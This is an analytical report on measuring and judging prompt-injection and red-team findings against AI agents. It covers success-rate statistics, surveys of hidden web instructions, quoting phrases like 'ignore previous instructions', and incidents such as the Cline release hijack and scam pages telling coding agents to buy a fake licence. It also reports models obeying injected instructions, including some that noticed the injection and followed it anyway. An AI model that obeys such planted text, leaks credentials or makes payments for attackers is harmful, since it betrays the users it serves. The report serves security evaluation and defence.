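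For the email company, the share of attacks that the agent finishes is the better estimate of the harm its current assistant could do, but the share the agent starts is a better warning of what could happen after the next upgrade.

### What the testers were told to look for

Success rates also depend on the instructions a red team receives. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some instructions were only to make the AI behave badly, while others named a risk and divided it into detailed categories.

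To measure the effect, the researchers took the instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. This gave 45 versions. A single attacking model then followed every version against five open models, producing about 20,800 usable results:

| Instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With worked examples | 21.7% |
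| Without worked examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of the harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

The examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, so something else about those sets may explain the first two differences. The researchers did deliberately vary the level of detail, and its effect depended on the harm and the model. Against GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned only physical harm and 5.3% when they asked specifically about making the poison ricin. The lower rate is probably because the model has strong safeguards on that subject.

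Feffer and colleagues estimate that changing the kind of harm named in the attackers' instructions shifts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. Those factors would raise a 15% success rate to about 18% and 19%, respectively. So if two red teams with different instructions report 15% for one model and 19% for another, the instructions could account for most of the gap. The attackers were models, and people may respond differently to the same instructions.

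A red team's instructions also limit what a clean result covers. If the email company asks its red team to steal messages and the team fails, the company still won't know whether an attacker could make the assistant leave an urgent message out of a summary.

### How repeated attempts change the rate

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. That sounds negligible, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

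```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

With p = 0.5%, 100 attempts give a 39% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attempts give a 99% chance.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the outcomes are unrelated, which is rarely true. Suppose half of the company's mailboxes are immune to an attack, perhaps because of how their owners use the assistant, and each attempt on the other half works 1% of the time. The average success rate is still 0.5%. But 100 attempts on one randomly chosen mailbox have a 32% chance of succeeding at least once, instead of the 39% the formula gives, and 1,000 attempts have a 50% chance instead of 99%, because attempts on an immune mailbox always fail.

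Published attack success rates often rise more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. When Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, according to VentureBeat. Independent attempts would have made failure practically certain long before the 200th. The same model had a 0% failure rate in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts, so no single number describes its resistance.

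Resending the same prompt helps an attacker less than sending a new one. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a kind of attack that worked about half the time on a small open model. Ten independent attempts at that rate would almost always include a success, but the paper puts the chance of at least one success at 93.6% if the attacker resends one prompt ten times.

An attacker who learns from each failure can do much better than the formula predicts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes a test of web agents on 1,024 tasks. The researchers first tried a fixed malicious text, then revised it in response to the agent's behaviour, making up to 64 attempts in all. The third column below shows what the formula would predict from the fixed text alone:

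| Model | Fixed text, one attempt | Predicted for 64 independent attempts | Observed, up to 64 attempts with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.9% |

Sonnet 5 looked four times as vulnerable as GPT-5.5 on single attempts, so someone who saw only those rates would have chosen GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 was more than twice as vulnerable as Sonnet 5 when the attacker could adapt. The formula's prediction was far too low for three of these models and far too high for Sonnet 5, so there is no reliable way to convert a single-attempt rate into the rate for an adaptive attacker.

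Attack success rates also depend on the kind of harm attempted. Adaptive attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 81.4% of the time when they only had to change the agent's answer, but 28.5% when they had to change something in an application. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 40.6% and 7.9%. The first rate is the relevant one for a company whose assistant can only write summaries, while the second matters more if the assistant can move money.

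The company can limit repeated attempts by blocking suspicious senders, but an attacker can also try many customers once each. If an email has a 0.5% chance of working on each of 100,000 customers, the expected number of victims is 500, whether or not the attempts are independent. If they are independent, the actual number will almost certainly be close to 500. At the other extreme, the same text works on the shared model for every customer or for none, so the company has a 0.5% chance of losing every mailbox and a 99.5% chance of losing none.

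### What a clean result can rule out

Developers now sometimes get a clean result, meaning a test in which no attack succeeds. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios.

The true success rate could still be above zero. A common way to set an upper limit is to find the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. If n attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives:

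```
upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If a model answers none of them harmfully, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this bound.

For 129 scenarios, the upper bound on the share of similar scenarios in which the attack would work is 2.3%. Opus 5 may still be vulnerable elsewhere. In Gray Swan's more general injection test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against it 2.0% of the time.

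A very small test rules out little, even if every attack fails. If an attack fails five times out of five, its true success rate could be as high as 45% by this method, or 43% by Wilson's interval, another standard method. In the live tests of code reviewers on GitHub, the attack that tried to steal a token through a pull request's description failed all five times. By itself, that result is consistent with an attack that never works or one that works two times in five.

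Kaur also calculates how often a test would come back clean even though the model has a real weakness:

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% |

A model that fails on one in a thousand prompts has a 59% chance of getting through a 520-prompt test with no failures. Testers would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

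Likelihood ratios work for clean results just as they did for AgentDojo's verdicts. Suppose the email company hopes an update has halved its assistant's failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and thinks the update is equally likely to have worked or done nothing. It runs 520 attacks and none succeeds. The chance of this clean result was 59% if the update did nothing and 77% if it worked. Dividing 59% by 77% gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, so the probability that the update did nothing falls only from 50% to about 44%.

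With a starting rate of 1 in 100, a clean result would have a 0.5% chance if the update did nothing and a 7.4% chance if it halved the rate. The ratio of these chances is about 0.07, so the probability that the update did nothing falls from 50% to about 7%. This is strong evidence that the update helped, but the same clean result would be almost no evidence if the failure had been rare to begin with.

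At these higher rates, even one success in 520 attacks would be evidence that the update worked, because the company would expect about five successes if the update had failed and between two and three if it had worked. The company should still fix whatever let that attack succeed.

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator judges releasing an unsafe model to be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The model has one of two possible failure rates, the higher being twice the lower, and the regulator initially thinks they are equally likely. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, the regulator needs to see 915 prompts without a failure before approving the model. If it is 1 in 10,000, the regulator needs about 92,000. Kaur concludes that for very rare failures, larger benchmarks become impractical and developers need another kind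 of evidence.

### Similar prompts and known weaknesses

These calculations treat every prompt as a fresh, independent test. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that resists one version will probably resist the others. Kaur uses a standard correction:

```
effective number of prompts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)
```

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ measures how closely results within a family agree, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for identical results. If 520 prompts come in families of 25 and ρ is just 0.1, they carry about as much information as 153 independent prompts. The upper bound after a clean result then rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. (Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model for a published figure.)

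Developers rarely report enough to make the correction. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and on one of the four prompts about half of the responses were bad. Readers can't work out the share of all responses that were bad, which is closer to what a user would experience than the share of prompts.

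If an expert running an adaptive attack sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires someone to start again without the first expert's notes. A company that counts each message as a trial will greatly overstate its evidence.

A clean result also means little if the attacks were too weak to find anything. Kaur therefore recommends a positive control, which means running the same attacks on a target known to be vulnerable. The email company could use a release from before it fixed a serious flaw, or a copy of the current assistant with a flaw put back.

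Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe assistants and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against the company's assistant, the odds that the assistant is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable assistants, perhaps because the judge counts harmless behaviour as a success, one failure would lower the odds by only a third. Testers need to know the success rates against both unsafe and acceptable assistants, and an attack success rate gives at most one of them.

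A positive control would have exposed the problem with InjecAgent and ToolEmu, the two simulators in which every code review attack failed. But a control can't catch every problem. If the company's assistant recognises the test and the older release doesn't, the attacks will look better at finding weaknesses than they are.

### Tests that miss the attacks that matter

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but only for the kind of attack the testers sampled. If Zhao and colleagues had run a million more attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through local files and code-sharing posts, and all had failed, the upper bound on the success rate would have dropped to almost zero. The model would still have obeyed the attacks sent by group chat, and re-weighting the other results would not have revealed this.

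The same problem affects public challenges. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, discusses one in which all of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent samples, they would imply an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate. But that bound applies only to attempts by people like those who took part, and Willison warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed.

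Small differences between a test and a product can change an attack's success rate. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* reports that attacks diverted six leading models in 25% of tasks on average, and that a small change to the interface or context could double the success rate.

Kaur tried to measure how far two well-known benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from ordinary use by comparing their prompts with 9,089 real requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Pairs of benchmark prompts had an average text similarity of about 0.18, compared with about 0.06 when a benchmark prompt was paired with a real request. A word-based method and a neural network method gave nearly the same result. By other measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real requests, so agreement between them wouldn't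 show that either represents ordinary use.

This gap is a good reason not to treat a benchmark's failure rate as the rate in everyday conversations, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. Most people who talk to a chatbot aren't attacking it, so a good collection of attacks should look different from their requests. The similarity scores also can't show whether two texts exploit the same weakness. A fake invoice and a fake meeting request may share few words but fool an assistant in the same way.

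Researchers would need a large collection of real attacks to measure how much benchmark attacks differ from them, and Kaur knows of no public collection. Kaur thinks building one should take priority over enlarging the existing benchmarks.

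## Do real attackers use the attacks that researchers find?

So far, criminals seem to have made little use of the attacks that researchers publish. Two large searches of the web found many hidden instructions aimed at AI systems, but most were pranks, promotion or attempts to keep AI away. Real abuse does happen, though, and in one case in early 2026, an intruder may have exploited a weakness before the researcher who found it published anything.

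### From a weakness to a loss

A weakness costs nobody anything until someone uses it against a real target. The expected harm from one kind of attack is the product of four factors:

```
expected harm = exposure × chance of meeting the attack × success rate × loss
```

Exposure is the number of emails, web pages or other outside items that the product reads in a given period. The chance of meeting the attack is the share of those items that contain it. The success rate is how often the attack reaches its goal when the product reads an item that contains it. The loss is the average damage from a successful attack.

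Suppose the email company's assistant reads 10 million emails a month, and one in a million contains a particular attack. The attack works 5% of the time and costs the victim $20,000 when it does. The assistant reads ten of these emails a month, so the expected harm is 10 × 0.05 × $20,000, or $10,000 a month.

Red teams mostly measure the success rate. If attackers start sending a hundred times as many of these emails, the expected harm rises to $1 million a month, even though the assistant is no more vulnerable than before.

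The company should do this calculation separately for each kind of attack, because an overall average could mix thousands of harmless pranks with a few attempts on the most valuable mailboxes.

### What people hide in web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched for instructions to AI systems at 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers looked for about 4,000 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and reviewed the matches. About half were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The researchers confirmed 15,387 injections, 12,075 of them in Common Crawl and the rest through two search engines for internet-connected machines.

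Most of the injections repeat the same few texts, and 54 templates account for 95% of them. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, tells the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. The researchers sorted the injections by aim:

| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
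| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override the model's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

(An injection can have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total.)

Thousands of these injections are defensive. For example, an employer might hide a line in an application form that tells any AI to include a particular word, which exposes automated applicants. Only 13 injections were attempts to steal data, and nine of those targeted only the model's hidden instructions. Another 157 were attempts to make an agent run commands, such as one that deletes a database.

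Site operators wrote 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that other people had supplied, such as job advertisements, and less than 2% were in visitors' comments and posts. In Evtimov and colleagues' benchmark WASP, the attacker posts as an ordinary member of a site, which was rare in this survey.

The injections also tend to stay up for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues checked older copies of the affected pages and found an injection in about two thirds of the copies from a year earlier. This suggests many page owners add the text once and leave it. A criminal trying to beat current models would probably keep revising it.

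### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues then took 100 different injections from the survey and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials:

| What the model received | Obeyed the injection | Failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
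| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full response from the server | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models reading plain text obeyed most often of any group, 8% of the time. Larger models and commercial ones obeyed between 2.4% and 3.4% of the time in that format.

About 87% of the injections in the survey were invisible to human readers. HTML can show a model that a sentence is hidden, for instance because its letters are white on a white background. Plain text removes that clue, so the injection looks like any other sentence. But the low rates for HTML and full responses overstate the benefit, because many of those pages were too long for some models to process. The snapshots are a fairer comparison, since they caused few failures and still cut the rate from 3.9% to 1.1%, though some of that drop may have happened because a snapshot left out the hidden text.

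In six trials, the model pointed out the injected malicious instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These trials measured only whether the text changed a summary. The models had no tools, so the results don't show how often an agent would go on to send a file or make a payment.

### Google's search

Google published a similar search of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match and had people check the results. Many of the injections were pranks. One was an instruction for AI assistants to tweet like a bird, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*. Others were meant to promote a business, add helpful context to summaries or drive AI agents away. One site lured agents to a page that never finishes loading.

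A small number were malicious. Some asked for passwords or other data, and others tried to delete all the files on the user's computer. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work. It found few advanced attacks of any kind, and in particular little use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would roughly triple in a year, but three months is a short period for projecting a trend. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the increase could have been from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

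In the same week, the security company Forcepoint reported its own examples from live websites (Help Net Security, *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*).

### What both searches missed

Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. It also contains no private emails, company documents or workplace chats, which are most of what an office assistant reads. A website can show malicious text only to AI agents and serve Common Crawl a harmless page. Neither search looked for instructions hidden in images, and both probably missed most injections in languages other than English.

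The method was also bound to find mostly blunt commands, because both teams searched for phrases that researchers already associate with prompt injection. The disguised text that worked better on GPT-5 in Hofer and colleagues' tests need not contain any of those phrases. Google may therefore have reported low sophistication partly because of what it searched for.

For these reasons, Khodayari and colleagues present their count as a minimum. Nobody knows how many injections they missed.

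### Eight pages in a million

The first survey gives a rough value for the chance of meeting an injection on the open web. The researchers found 9,676 affected pages among the 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl:

```
9,676 ÷ 1,200,000,000 ≈ 0.000008, or about 8 per million pages
```

An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would encounter about three affected pages a year. The models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. At that rate, the agent would follow an injection roughly once every 20 years. The result would most likely be nonsensical text in a summary.

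If a large product has 100,000 customers, each with an agent that reads 100 pages a day, the agents together read 10 million pages a day. They would encounter about 80 affected pages and obey one or two injections daily. Attempts to steal data would still be rare. The survey found them on at most ten pages in the archive, so the agents would encounter one about every 12 days.

These estimates assume that agents choose pages at random, which they don't. The 9,676 pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million sites in the survey, so most agents might never see an injection, but an agent that works all day on one of those sites could meet them constantly. The researchers also found lower rates on the most popular sites. But an attacker can raise a malicious page's search ranking, so that agents find it more often than they would by choosing pages at random.

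The average of 8 per million doesn't measure the risk from a targeted attack, because the attacker chooses the target. Suppose someone emails a malicious invoice to an assistant that pays a company's bills. The assistant reads every invoice, so it is almost certain to read this one. If the attack has a 5% chance of diverting $1 million, the expected loss from that email is $50,000. A survey of web pages wouldn't include the email. Even if the attacker used a web page instead, one more page would barely change the average.

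### Demonstrations and actual abuse

News reports often describe a researcher's demonstration and a criminal's attack in much the same language. These cases from 2025 and 2026 include both:

| Case | When reported | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | 2025 | Researchers' demonstration |
| Scam page aimed at AI advertisement reviewers | First half of 2026 | Real attempt |
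| Unauthorised release of Cline | February 2026 | Actual abuse |
| Fake software documentation and fake DeBank site | July 2026 | Real attempts, no confirmed AI victim |
| Hijacking of Claude for Chrome | July 2026 | Researchers' demonstration |
| Data-theft flaw in Amazon's Kiro | August 2026 | Report of a weakness |
| Alibaba Cloud's prompts to visiting agents | December 2026 | Actual use by a company |

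There is no known attack on customers through EchoLeak, so the time from publication to abuse can't be measured. Google's search can't show whether criminals tried something similar, because EchoLeak arrived by email.

### The unauthorised Cline release

Cline, one of the coding assistants that Xie, Liu and colleagues attacked, has more than five million installations. In December 2025 its developers added an AI agent to its GitHub repository to sort incoming bug reports. The agent was similar to the automated code reviewers in *GitInject*, and anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by filing a report.

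The security researcher Adnan Khan describes in *Clinejection* (2026) how an outsider could use this to take control of Cline's releases. The harness pasted the title of each report into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands. An attacker could put an instruction in the title that made the agent run the attacker's code. That code could alter stored files that Cline's nightly build reused. The altered files could then steal the nightly build's publishing credentials, which also worked for Cline's main releases.

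Khan tested the first step on a copy of the project with Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline used, and it followed the injected instructions every time. Opus 4.5 had been the most resistant model in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, but that result was a very poor guide to this product, whose harness put a stranger's text inside the agent's instructions.

The dates come mostly from Khan. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* adds the test reports on 31 January:

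| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately and gets no useful reply over the following weeks |
| 31 January | A suspected attacker opens and closes several test reports |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly builds fail in a way that suggests tampering |
| 9 February | Khan publishes, and Cline removes the agent the same day |
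| 10 February | Someone anonymously tells Khan that they have working Cline credentials |
| 17 February | Someone publishes an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program |

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the abuse to eight days after Khan's post. That is correct for the release, but the intruder had probably started at least nine days before the post, so the post may not have given the intruder the idea. It did get Cline to fix a flaw that it had left open for 39 days after the private report. The credential still worked on 17 February because Cline had revoked the wrong one.

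Earlier research may have helped the intruder more. In 2025, the security company Aikido published PromptPwnd, which described the same kind of faulty set-up. Khan had also released a tool for tampering with GitHub's stored files, and thinks the intruder may have used it. It isn't certain that the intruder got in through the AI agent, though Khan considers that the most obvious route.

The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. It installed OpenClaw, the agent that Zhao and colleagues tested, without asking the user. Cline says that the release delivered no malicious code and that its code editor extensions were unaffected. The harm was therefore small compared with what the same access allowed. Khan had warned that an attacker could send malware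 to millions of programmers through automatic updates.

### Cases from the second half of 2026

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes the two best-documented criminal campaigns from this period. In the first, attackers built a fake documentation website for a piece of software and pushed it up the search results. They used hidden text to tell coding agents that fixing an error required buying a $3 licence.

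To test this attack, Zscaler built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit and ran it with 26 models. No real money was at stake. Four models paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but for larger amounts, and Zscaler suspects these came from earlier scams. The site also asked human visitors to pay. The report doesn't show that any real user's agent bought the fake licence.

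The second campaign imitated DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included hidden instructions for models to rank the fake site first. When Zscaler's agent also had the real site to compare, none of the 26 models accepted the fake one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. The attack's success therefore depended on what else the agent had read, which an attacker on the open web can't easily control.

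An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), says that the two campaigns resulted in "financial losses". A language model wrote the entry's summary, and Zscaler's evidence doesn't support the claim of losses. Anyone who counts incidents from such databases may count attempts as harm.

Papers first showed the general technique, indirect prompt injection, working against real applications in 2023, about three years before these campaigns. The comparison is loose, because earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed and few agents could make payments in 2023.

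Researchers kept finding new weaknesses in the meantime. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four demonstrations that appeared within about ten days in July. In one, the security company Manifold showed that another browser extension could forge a mouse click to make Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail. The attack needed no prompt injection because Claude for Chrome never checked whether the click was real. In August, *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that malicious files in a project could make Amazon's coding assistant leak data once a user opened the project and sent the assistant a message.

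The Alibaba case is harder to classify. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud called this an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop. Khodayari and colleagues had found many sites using injections to identify AI visitors, but asking for a user's local data goes much further. The prompts could expose users' private information even if the company only wanted to block bots.

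### Why criminals have not done more

In May 2026, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* reported only a handful of confirmed prompt injection victims. Darktrace sells security software, so it has little commercial reason to play down the threat. There may be more victims who don't know what happened.

Proofpoint, a security company that watches criminal forums, explains in *Notes from Underground* that criminals already make money by tricking people, so they have little reason to switch to tricking software. Google adds that these attacks used to be difficult and that hijacked agents often failed to complete the malicious task. Evtimov and colleagues also found that the hijacked agents they tested in 2025 often failed to finish the task. Both obstacles are shrinking as agents improve and criminals use AI to automate their own work.

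Some criminals are now preparing to attack agents. Proofpoint found tools for sale, from about $150 a month, that hide instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. A malicious invitation can appear in a victim's calendar before the victim accepts it, and an assistant that summarises the day's meetings may then read it. Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and doubts that agents would read the instructions in one of the sample PDFs. It also mentions a real scam page that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had found earlier in the year. The page contained hidden text meant to persuade AI advertisement reviewers to approve it.

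A criminal who makes $3 per victim, as in the fake licence scam, would need 50 payments a month to cover the subscription for one of these tools. One confidential financial file could be worth far more than the subscription, so criminals who want a particular company's files may be among the first to find the tools worthwhile. Their emails and invitations would never appear in a survey of the public web.

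## How should a red-team finding be judged?

A company that receives a red-team report has to decide what to do before it knows whether criminals will adopt the attack. It can fix something, test further or set the report aside. The evidence so far suggests eight criteria for that decision. They combine findings from many studies, but no study has validated them as a set.

| Criterion | Evidence that meets it | Sign that it fails |
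|---|---|---|
| Cause: testers know why the attack works, and the deployed system has the same weakness | A paired test that changes only the suspected cause | Nobody can explain the success, or the product lacks the feature that the attack exploits |
| Attacker: access, knowledge and number of tries are realistic | An outsider's account, public information and a limit on attempts | The attacker sees replies or hidden instructions that a real one wouldn't |
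| Environment: the parts that decide the outcome were real | The product's own harness, permissions, filters and files | Imitation tools that return empty or invented replies |
| Harm: testers measured success as the harm itself | A check of what changed, such as a sent email or a published password | A judge that looks for a phrase, or counts attacks the agent only started |
| Range: the attack survives changes of task, model and environment | Reruns with new wording, other tasks, other models and a second platform | One prompt, one task and one model |
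| Sample: the report states the sample and the uncertainty | The number of attempts and successes, with a range for the true rate | A bare percentage, or the best of many tries |
| Date: the version is current | Exact versions of the model and harness, and a recent rerun | A retired model, or a product that has since changed |
| Motive: someone has a reason and an opportunity to attack | A plausible gain and a route to the target, or attempts by real attackers | An attack that costs more than it could earn |

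Whether a weakness exists in a product depends mostly on the cause, the environment and the date. How often an attack succeeds depends more on the attacker, the range and the sample. The harm depends on what a successful attack does and who would want that result. A finding can therefore fail half the criteria and still be a correct warning.

### What good evidence looks like

*GitInject* isolated the cause of an attack's success by sending Google's code reviewer the same instruction by two routes. The instruction was meant to make it reveal the key that gives it access to Google's models. It failed all five times against each of three Gemini models when it was in the description of a proposed change, but worked all five times from a configuration file. Since the wording was the same, the difference must come from the trust that the harness gives the file. A company whose assistant never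 loads such files from strangers doesn't have this weakness, however well the attack works elsewhere.

Judging a red-team finding includes asking how many tries a real attacker would get. Wang, Knight and colleagues argue that a realistic attack on a closed model should use a limited number of queries, because the operator can patch the model or ban the user. That limit matters less for products like Cursor and Cline, because attackers can install them and practise on their own computers.

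An unrealistic environment can accurately predict how well one attack works and still be badly wrong about others. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, a program that stood in for a log-reading model predicted a 95% success rate for one attack, and the real rate was 96%. A tester who checked only that attack would have trusted the program, but across three kinds of task, its predictions correlated with the real results at only 0.22 to 0.47.

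Automatic scorers can report successes that never happened. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test that produced a large number of apparent jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that the scorer had flagged because they quoted the harmful request. The paper estimates that the scorers supplied with most red-teaming tools catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies. If 100 out of 1,000 attacks worked, such a scorer would flag 90 of them along with 270 of the 900 failures, so only a quarter of the reported successes would be real.

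Even a correctly scored success can be trivial or disastrous. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* grades each run by the worst thing the agent did, on a seven-level scale. The grade depends on whether the user can undo the action, whether it affects anyone else and whether it gives someone new access. The top level is for a series of increasingly harmful actions. One defence, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40%. But the number of runs in the two most serious levels rose from one to three out of 50. The success rate alone wouldn't have shown that increase, which could easily be chance.

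To judge how widely a red-team finding applies, a reader needs to know what the testers think it covers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that each study state the people, tasks, organisations and AI systems to which its findings should apply, and what evidence would justify applying them more widely. Red teams could do the same. For example, reporting that an attack works on the March release when the user asks for a summary is more useful than reporting that the assistant is vulnerable.

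A large sample can be less informative than it looks. Xie, Liu and colleagues ran 100 test cases on each coding assistant, but these used only ten malicious commands. If results for the same command have a correlation of 0.3, Kaur's correction reduces the 100 cases to the equivalent of about 27 independent ones.

The date criterion requires more than the name of a model. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that security claims also give the harness version, the agent's permissions, its computing budget and the boundary between trusted and untrusted content. Without these details, a company that reruns an old attack and sees it fail can't tell whether an update fixed the weakness or the rerun used a different setup.

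The best evidence about attackers' motives is a record of what they choose to do. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied how players of the password game chose their attacks. When an attack beat a player, that player used it against someone else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.03% for similar attacks that were circulating but had never reached the player. Most of this reuse came from players who were already attacking others. The game permitted theft, so the 10% is not an estimate of criminal behaviour, but it suggests that an attack with a visible payoff will spread among people who already have a reason to use it.

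### Two published proposals

Wang, Knight and colleagues make several of the same points in their 2025 roadmap. They ask red teams to consider how their test differs from the real threat in the attacker's resources, skill and motivation, in the environment, and in how the model interprets the situation. They also recommend assuming a larger difference when testers replace a dangerous task with a harmless one.

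They define success as a violation of the product's own safety rules, which is easier to check than harm. They also want red teams to look for harms that the rules don't mention, since the rules may leave out something important. They recommend testing each safeguard alone as well as all of them together, because a strong filter can hide a weak model. This corrects a weakness in the environment criterion. An attack that the email company's filter always stops is a false alarm today, but the company should still know about it in case it replaces the filter.

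The roadmap is mainly an argument about research priorities. It sets no minimum sample size and no rule for when a finding is out of date.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies to assess how mature the evidence on agent security is, and looks closely at 22 of them, along with 11 benchmarks. Only seven of the 22 tested a defence, and 16 tested single agents rather than groups of agents working together. The review selected studies that had released code, data or other materials, so these counts don't describe the whole field.

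Their review distinguishes between changing a model's reply, changing an agent's goal or action, and causing a verified change in an outside system. Only the last would fully meet the harm criterion. They also want researchers to record the agent's stored memory, its tool versions and a full log of the run, because the same prompt can lead to different actions when the memory or tools change.

How long an attack lasts is relevant to the eight criteria but isn't one of them. An attacker might plant a false memory in one session that changes what the agent does weeks later. A company should include an attack's duration when it estimates harm, since one success could affect many later tasks.

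Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues give no overall maturity score and leave open how to compare evidence about different threats. They discuss two studies of agents that pass messages along a chain. Chains were particularly vulnerable when an attacker altered the messages, but leaked relatively little private information when one agent tried to extract it from another. A single security score for chains would hide this difference. Counting how many of the eight criteria a finding meets would cause the same problem, because meeting seven can't make up for a test environment that lacked the product's main defence.

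### Three findings compared

The table below applies the criteria to a typical winning attack from the password game Tensor Trust, the automated tool descriptions from QueryIPI and the malicious configuration files from GitInject. The last three rows give the verdicts.

| | Tensor Trust attack | QueryIPI tool descriptions | GitInject configuration files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Partly known: models confuse instructions with other text, but some attacks rely on quirks | Mostly known: the harness puts a stranger's description among its instructions | Known: the same text usually fails by a less trusted route |
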